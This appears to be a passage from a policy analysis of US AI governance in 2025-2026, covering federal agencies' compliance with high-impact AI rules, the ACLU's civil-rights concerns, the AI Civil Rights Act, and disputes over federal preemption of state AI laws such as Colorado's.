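After 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not meet the minimum practices. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported widely varying answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, had filled in the required information for all 90 it had deployed. It had also retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply.

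Other agencies instead reclassified systems they had labeled high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records system was not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft assistants. That may well be correct for an office assistant. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security had not posted any updates.

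Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one in effect, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. An agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it reclassifies as not high-impact, so the small number of waivers doesn't show that agencies were meeting the requirements.

Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late. By then it had filled in most of the missing information, as FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had listed. ICE moved its license plate reader back to "pilot", a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices, although the department said the tool had been operating since September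 2025.

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, in use since 2019, scored immigrants on how likely they were to abscond. The other began screening job applicants' resumes in January 2026, before ICE had finished testing it. ICE did not say whether the rules prompted either decision.

These records show whether agencies completed their assessments, but not how many people lost a benefit or a job because of a faulty system. They therefore cannot be used to determine whether the harm the ACLU feared grew or shrank.

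### The "principal basis" loophole

The fraud example has a close parallel at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The agency's inspector general concluded that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to an inspector general's advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from the SBA's inventory. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to better identify high-impact uses.

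GAO, Congress's auditor, had already criticized the SBA in May 2026 for not consistently reporting its AI uses (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The two reviews show that outside scrutiny still works to some extent. But a borrower whose loan the model flagged could not have learned about the pilot from the public list.

Federal agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Wirtschafter found that for many of these, agencies gave the same reason, that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition of high-impact "extremely narrow". Friedler, who had worked on M-24-10, said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. Friedler's criticism also applies to M-24-10, which used the same phrase in its definition, though its wider list partly made up for the weakness.

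In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, encouraged agencies to read "high-impact" narrowly. It advised them that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies had been "overly cautious", according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

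OPM's position has some support in an OMB footnote, which says that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being a principal basis for the decision. But OMB also lists pre-employment screening among the presumed high-impact uses, and says a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed OPM's clearer instructions but objected that software could summarize and recommend candidates, with an obvious effect on who gets hired, and still be exempt from the minimum practices. His argument is stronger, because a manager who reads only the software's summaries of 300 applicants is unlikely to notice a good candidate it described badly.

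The exemption also depends on agencies having enough staff to do a real review. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff and budget cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also quotes a customs official who took the opposite view. Rojas was not announcing a policy, and he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and constant monitoring. Still, if other offices are as short-staffed as he described, many of the independent reviews that OPM has in mind could be very brief.

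### Protections outside OMB's rules

M-25-21 covers only federal agencies, so other decisions mattered more for private employers and lenders. The EEOC and the Labor Department both removed guidance on AI in hiring. Trump had also revoked the 1965 order under which the Labor Department policed most discrimination by federal contractors, so the contractor guidance Biden had asked for lost much of its legal basis.

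On 23 April 2025, Trump signed EO 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Under this doctrine, employers and lenders can be liable for a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if they did not intend to discriminate. Trump also ordered agencies to reassess pending disparate-impact cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act.

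Hiring and credit software is more likely to disadvantage a protected group through a pattern learned from past data than through an explicit rule, which is rare. Disparate impact is usually the best legal tool against such patterns. The EEOC could still have brought the iTutorGroup case under the new policy because it alleged a deliberate age limit, but a federal agency might not have brought a case about a biased ranking system. Rejected applicants can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII, where Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 1991, but they have to find the evidence themselves. The ACLU's fears about jobs and loans therefore had a firmer basis in EO 14281 than in the revocation of EO 14110.

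The national security gap that the ACLU had criticized in 2024 remained. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and it exempts the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, as M-24-10 did. Any further limits depended on the agencies' own policies and on Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which Trump had put under review on his first day in office.

The administration's 2026 plans to vet powerful AI models could revive some of EO 14110's provisions on safety testing by developers, although the plans are not binding, unlike Biden's reporting requirement. They would not restore the order's civil-rights provisions. Testing a general-purpose model cannot show whether a particular agency's fraud software wrongly flags disabled claimants, because that depends on the agency's data and on what its staff do with the result.

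## What the ACLU asked of Congress and the states

After Trump revoked EO 14110, the ACLU asked Congress to pass a civil-rights law for AI and to leave the states free to pass their own. OMB's rules apply only to federal agencies, and a later administration can rewrite them. Laws passed by Congress or state legislatures can also regulate private employers, lenders and landlords, and no president can revoke them.

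### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, both Democrats, reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act on 2 December 2025, according to *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Representative Jayapal's office. Government Executive (2025) noted that the first version, from September 2024, never got out of committee. Soon after the reintroduction, the ACLU of Oregon posted an article saying that the ACLU "strongly urges Congress to pass this bill".

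According to the article, existing civil-rights laws are hard to enforce against AI because applicants may be unaware of the software, the employer may not know that it is biased, and the developer may never have tested it. Anyone who sues over disparate impact also needs statistics on how the algorithm treats different groups, but the company can refuse to disclose the algorithm by calling it a trade secret.

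The bill would make companies look for discrimination before anyone sues. Markey explained the earlier version's duties section by section in *The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act*. If an employer wanted to rank job applicants with software, the employer and the developer would first have to check whether the tool might cause harm. If so, they would need an independent auditor to evaluate it before use. They would also have to certify that its benefits outweigh its harms and that a disparate impact is unlikely. Each year the employer would check whether the tool had harmed anyone, and bring in an auditor if it had.

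The bill would also close the "principal basis" loophole in OMB's rules by covering algorithms that assist human decisions as well as those that make them. An employer would therefore still have duties under the bill even if a manager signed the rejection.

| | M-24-10 | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Federal agencies | Developers and commercial users of AI |
| Outside audit | Not required | Required if the first check finds possible harm |
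| Notice | After an adverse decision | Before a person deals with the algorithm |
| Human alternative | Where practicable | Under rules from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Right to sue | None | Yes |
| Who can end it | OMB | Congress |

The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, would enforce the act, as could state attorneys general and the people harmed. According to Legisletter's *H.R. 6356*, the 2025 House bill would let an individual recover three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and let states seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue. The bill would also void agreements to use private arbitration that were made before a dispute arose.

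At $15,000 each, 200 successful claims would cost a company $3 million, about eight times what iTutorGroup paid to settle its age discrimination case. That would give employers a strong reason to test their software, but the audits would also cost money, and Markey's summary includes no exemption for small firms.

The bill's effect on federal benefit decisions is less clear. The ACLU's article lists government welfare benefits among the areas covered, and in *Senator Markey’s AI Civil Rights Act Endorser Quotes*, from the senator's office, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts spoke of regulating government agencies as well as companies. But Markey's summary defines a deployer as a "person" who uses an algorithm in interstate commerce, which does not obviously describe a federal agency that decides benefit claims.

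The reintroduced bill is still in committee in both chambers. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists five Senate sponsors, all Democrats, and no action after the referral to the Commerce Committee. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### What a state law can do

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, included provisions that EO 14110 lacked. The law was the first comprehensive US statute on algorithmic discrimination, according to LexisNexis (2026), and it applied to high-risk AI used for decisions in education, employment, financial services, healthcare and housing. Developers had to disclose information and reduce risks. Companies that used the systems also had a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

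Biden could not have imposed such duties on a private bank or employer by executive order without a statute giving him the power. A state legislature can impose them by passing a law. Trump could not revoke Colorado's law as he had revoked EO 14110, but Colorado itself changed the law before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

The ACLU has mostly defended state laws as a group. Its main statements on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, do not mention Colorado. Cody Venzke, an ACLU expert, told Quezada and Mimbela (2026) that a growing number of states regulate how employers and their vendors collect, use and share applicants' data. He said these laws make it clearer to applicants whether an automated system is evaluating them. OMB dropped this kind of notice for federal decisions.

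### The moratorium

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a provision to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It covered AI models and "automated decision systems," so it would have applied to software that sorts tenants or borrowers. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, warned in June that under the Senate's version, states that did not accept the freeze could lose billions in federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure.

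Venzke (2025) wrote to senators for the ACLU on 30 June, asking them to vote for an amendment that would remove the moratorium. He said the ACLU would count the vote in its ratings of senators. He argued that the moratorium would undermine existing protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment, and that state experiments would provide a foundation for later federal legislation. He also objected that states would have to choose between regulating AI and connecting rural communities to the internet.

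Much of the support Venzke cited came from Republicans. He quoted 17 Republican governors who had asked the Senate to let states "function as the laboratories of democracy". According to PBS, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 40 states and territories had written to Congress in May.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The ACLU has cited this vote ever since, but it is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than the margin suggests. The Center for American Progress (2025), which also opposed the moratorium, attributed the defeat to how its supporters had drafted it to fit the special rules for budget bills, and denied that nearly all senators opposed a ban on state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders tried again that November. That attempt also failed, but without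 a comparable vote, so the ACLU exaggerated when it later said that Congress had "twice overwhelmingly rejected" preemption.

### Federal money as leverage

Trump returned to the funding idea on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote. His AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and limit those funds if the state's rules might make them less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its work.

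The same day, the ACLU's Venzke said that the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress", and the organization urged the administration to rescind its "harmful and unlawful actions". This response was premature, since the plan consisted of recommendations and had not yet cost any state money. Venzke was more careful a week later, writing in *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* (2025) that the plan was not a legal document and that its legality would depend on how agencies carried it out.

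Venzke's constitutional argument relies on two limits on the Spending Clause, which lets the federal government attach conditions to the money it gives states. States must have clear notice of a condition when they accept the money, so the government cannot add one afterwards. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the funding, and he saw little connection between "unencumbered" AI development and programs for schools, broadband or cybersecurity.

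He argued that Congress had given the FCC authority over specific technologies such as telephones, radio and cable television. Some courts had let the agency block state regulation of internet phone calls, but only because it could already regulate the phone network those calls connected to.

Some commentators thought the plan would affect few programs, because few federal funds are "AI-related". Venzke agreed that this was a fair reading of the text but thought the terms were vague enough to abuse. He asked several congressional committees to hold hearings and take testimony from the Republican officials who had opposed the moratorium.

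Trump made the threat more concrete on 11 December 2025 with EO 14365. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025). It told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to any money from BEAD, the federal broadband program, that they didn't need for building networks.

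The order did not itself cancel any state law. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) pointed out that the Constitution does not give a president that power and that Congress had not delegated it.

Venzke's argument about the Action Plan applies well to this order, because states had joined BEAD years earlier and could not have known that their AI laws would affect their funding. His point about purpose is easier to dispute, because the government can answer that AI services depend on fast networks. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, because the drinking age affected road safety.

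But Congress had written the condition in that case. Trump had no similar statute for AI, and the Senate had just voted to remove a similar condition from a bill. This is probably the ACLU's best argument on funding, though the main lawsuits since the order have depended on other questions.

### The lawsuits over state laws

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is a form of expression and that SB 24-205 violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, claiming that the law forced developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, contrary to the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

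The ACLU regards unequal results as a sign that a tool may be unfair, while the Justice Department regards pressure to even out the results as discrimination in itself. The department would have a point if a lender could comply only by adjusting applicants' scores by race, but its case is weaker if the lender could instead remove an input that predicts race better than it predicts repayment.

Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the company's request for an injunction was pending, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration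 got much of what it wanted without a court ruling, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused Colorado to replace the law.

Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images has so far survived a similar challenge. xAI sued over the ban in July, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months before suing. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not consider whether the ban was constitutional. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on laws about hiring or lending, and none on the president's power over funds. xAI has appealed.

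In July 2026, the FTC also sought comments on a policy statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. The proposal also exposes a weakness in the AI Civil Rights Act, which relies on the FTC to write many of its rules. The bill's sponsors partly guarded against an unwilling FTC by letting states and individuals sue.

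### The case for a single standard

DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) summarizes the argument in EO 14365 that a patchwork of state laws could make compliance burdensome and harm innovation. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, gave examples at a conference on 1 December 2026. Some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do so. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers said such differences hurt small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

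The ACLU argues that Congress has offered no adequate substitute for the protections that the moratorium and the Action Plan would displace. Venzke wrote in 2025 that neither would replace them. Jina John, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, said in June 2026 that it was mostly governors and state legislatures, not Congress or the president, who had been trying to protect people from AI. She warned against giving technology companies "a blank check".

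This does not really address the cost of following many different laws, and the ACLU's case would be stronger if it did. But a strict national law would remove those differences just as well as a lenient one. The ACLU itself supports a national standard in the AI Civil Rights Act, so it disagrees with the industry mainly about how much a federal law should require and whether states may go further.

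### Congress in December 2026

John was responding to a draft by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, which Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ACLU said the draft would largely prohibit states from regulating AI developers, and that the prohibition could extend to privacy and antidiscrimination rules.

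The two representatives' bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than that warning suggests. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would leave in place generally applicable laws and state rules for those who use AI. A state could still regulate an employer that screens applicants with software, but it might not be able to make the software's developer commission an audit. The bill's effect would depend heavily on how broadly courts read "developer", since some employers build or modify their own tools.

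*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators had been negotiating a separate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. States have continued to legislate despite Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. They could hold the first hearings on the AI Civil Rights Act, but the bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. A compromise on preemption looks more likely. On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set a minimum standard that would override only less protective state laws.

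Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to go further and match the strongest state protections. Trahan's version would meet part of the ACLU's objection, but someone would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". The comparison is easy when two laws set different fines for the same offense, but much harder when one requires an audit and the other gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation.
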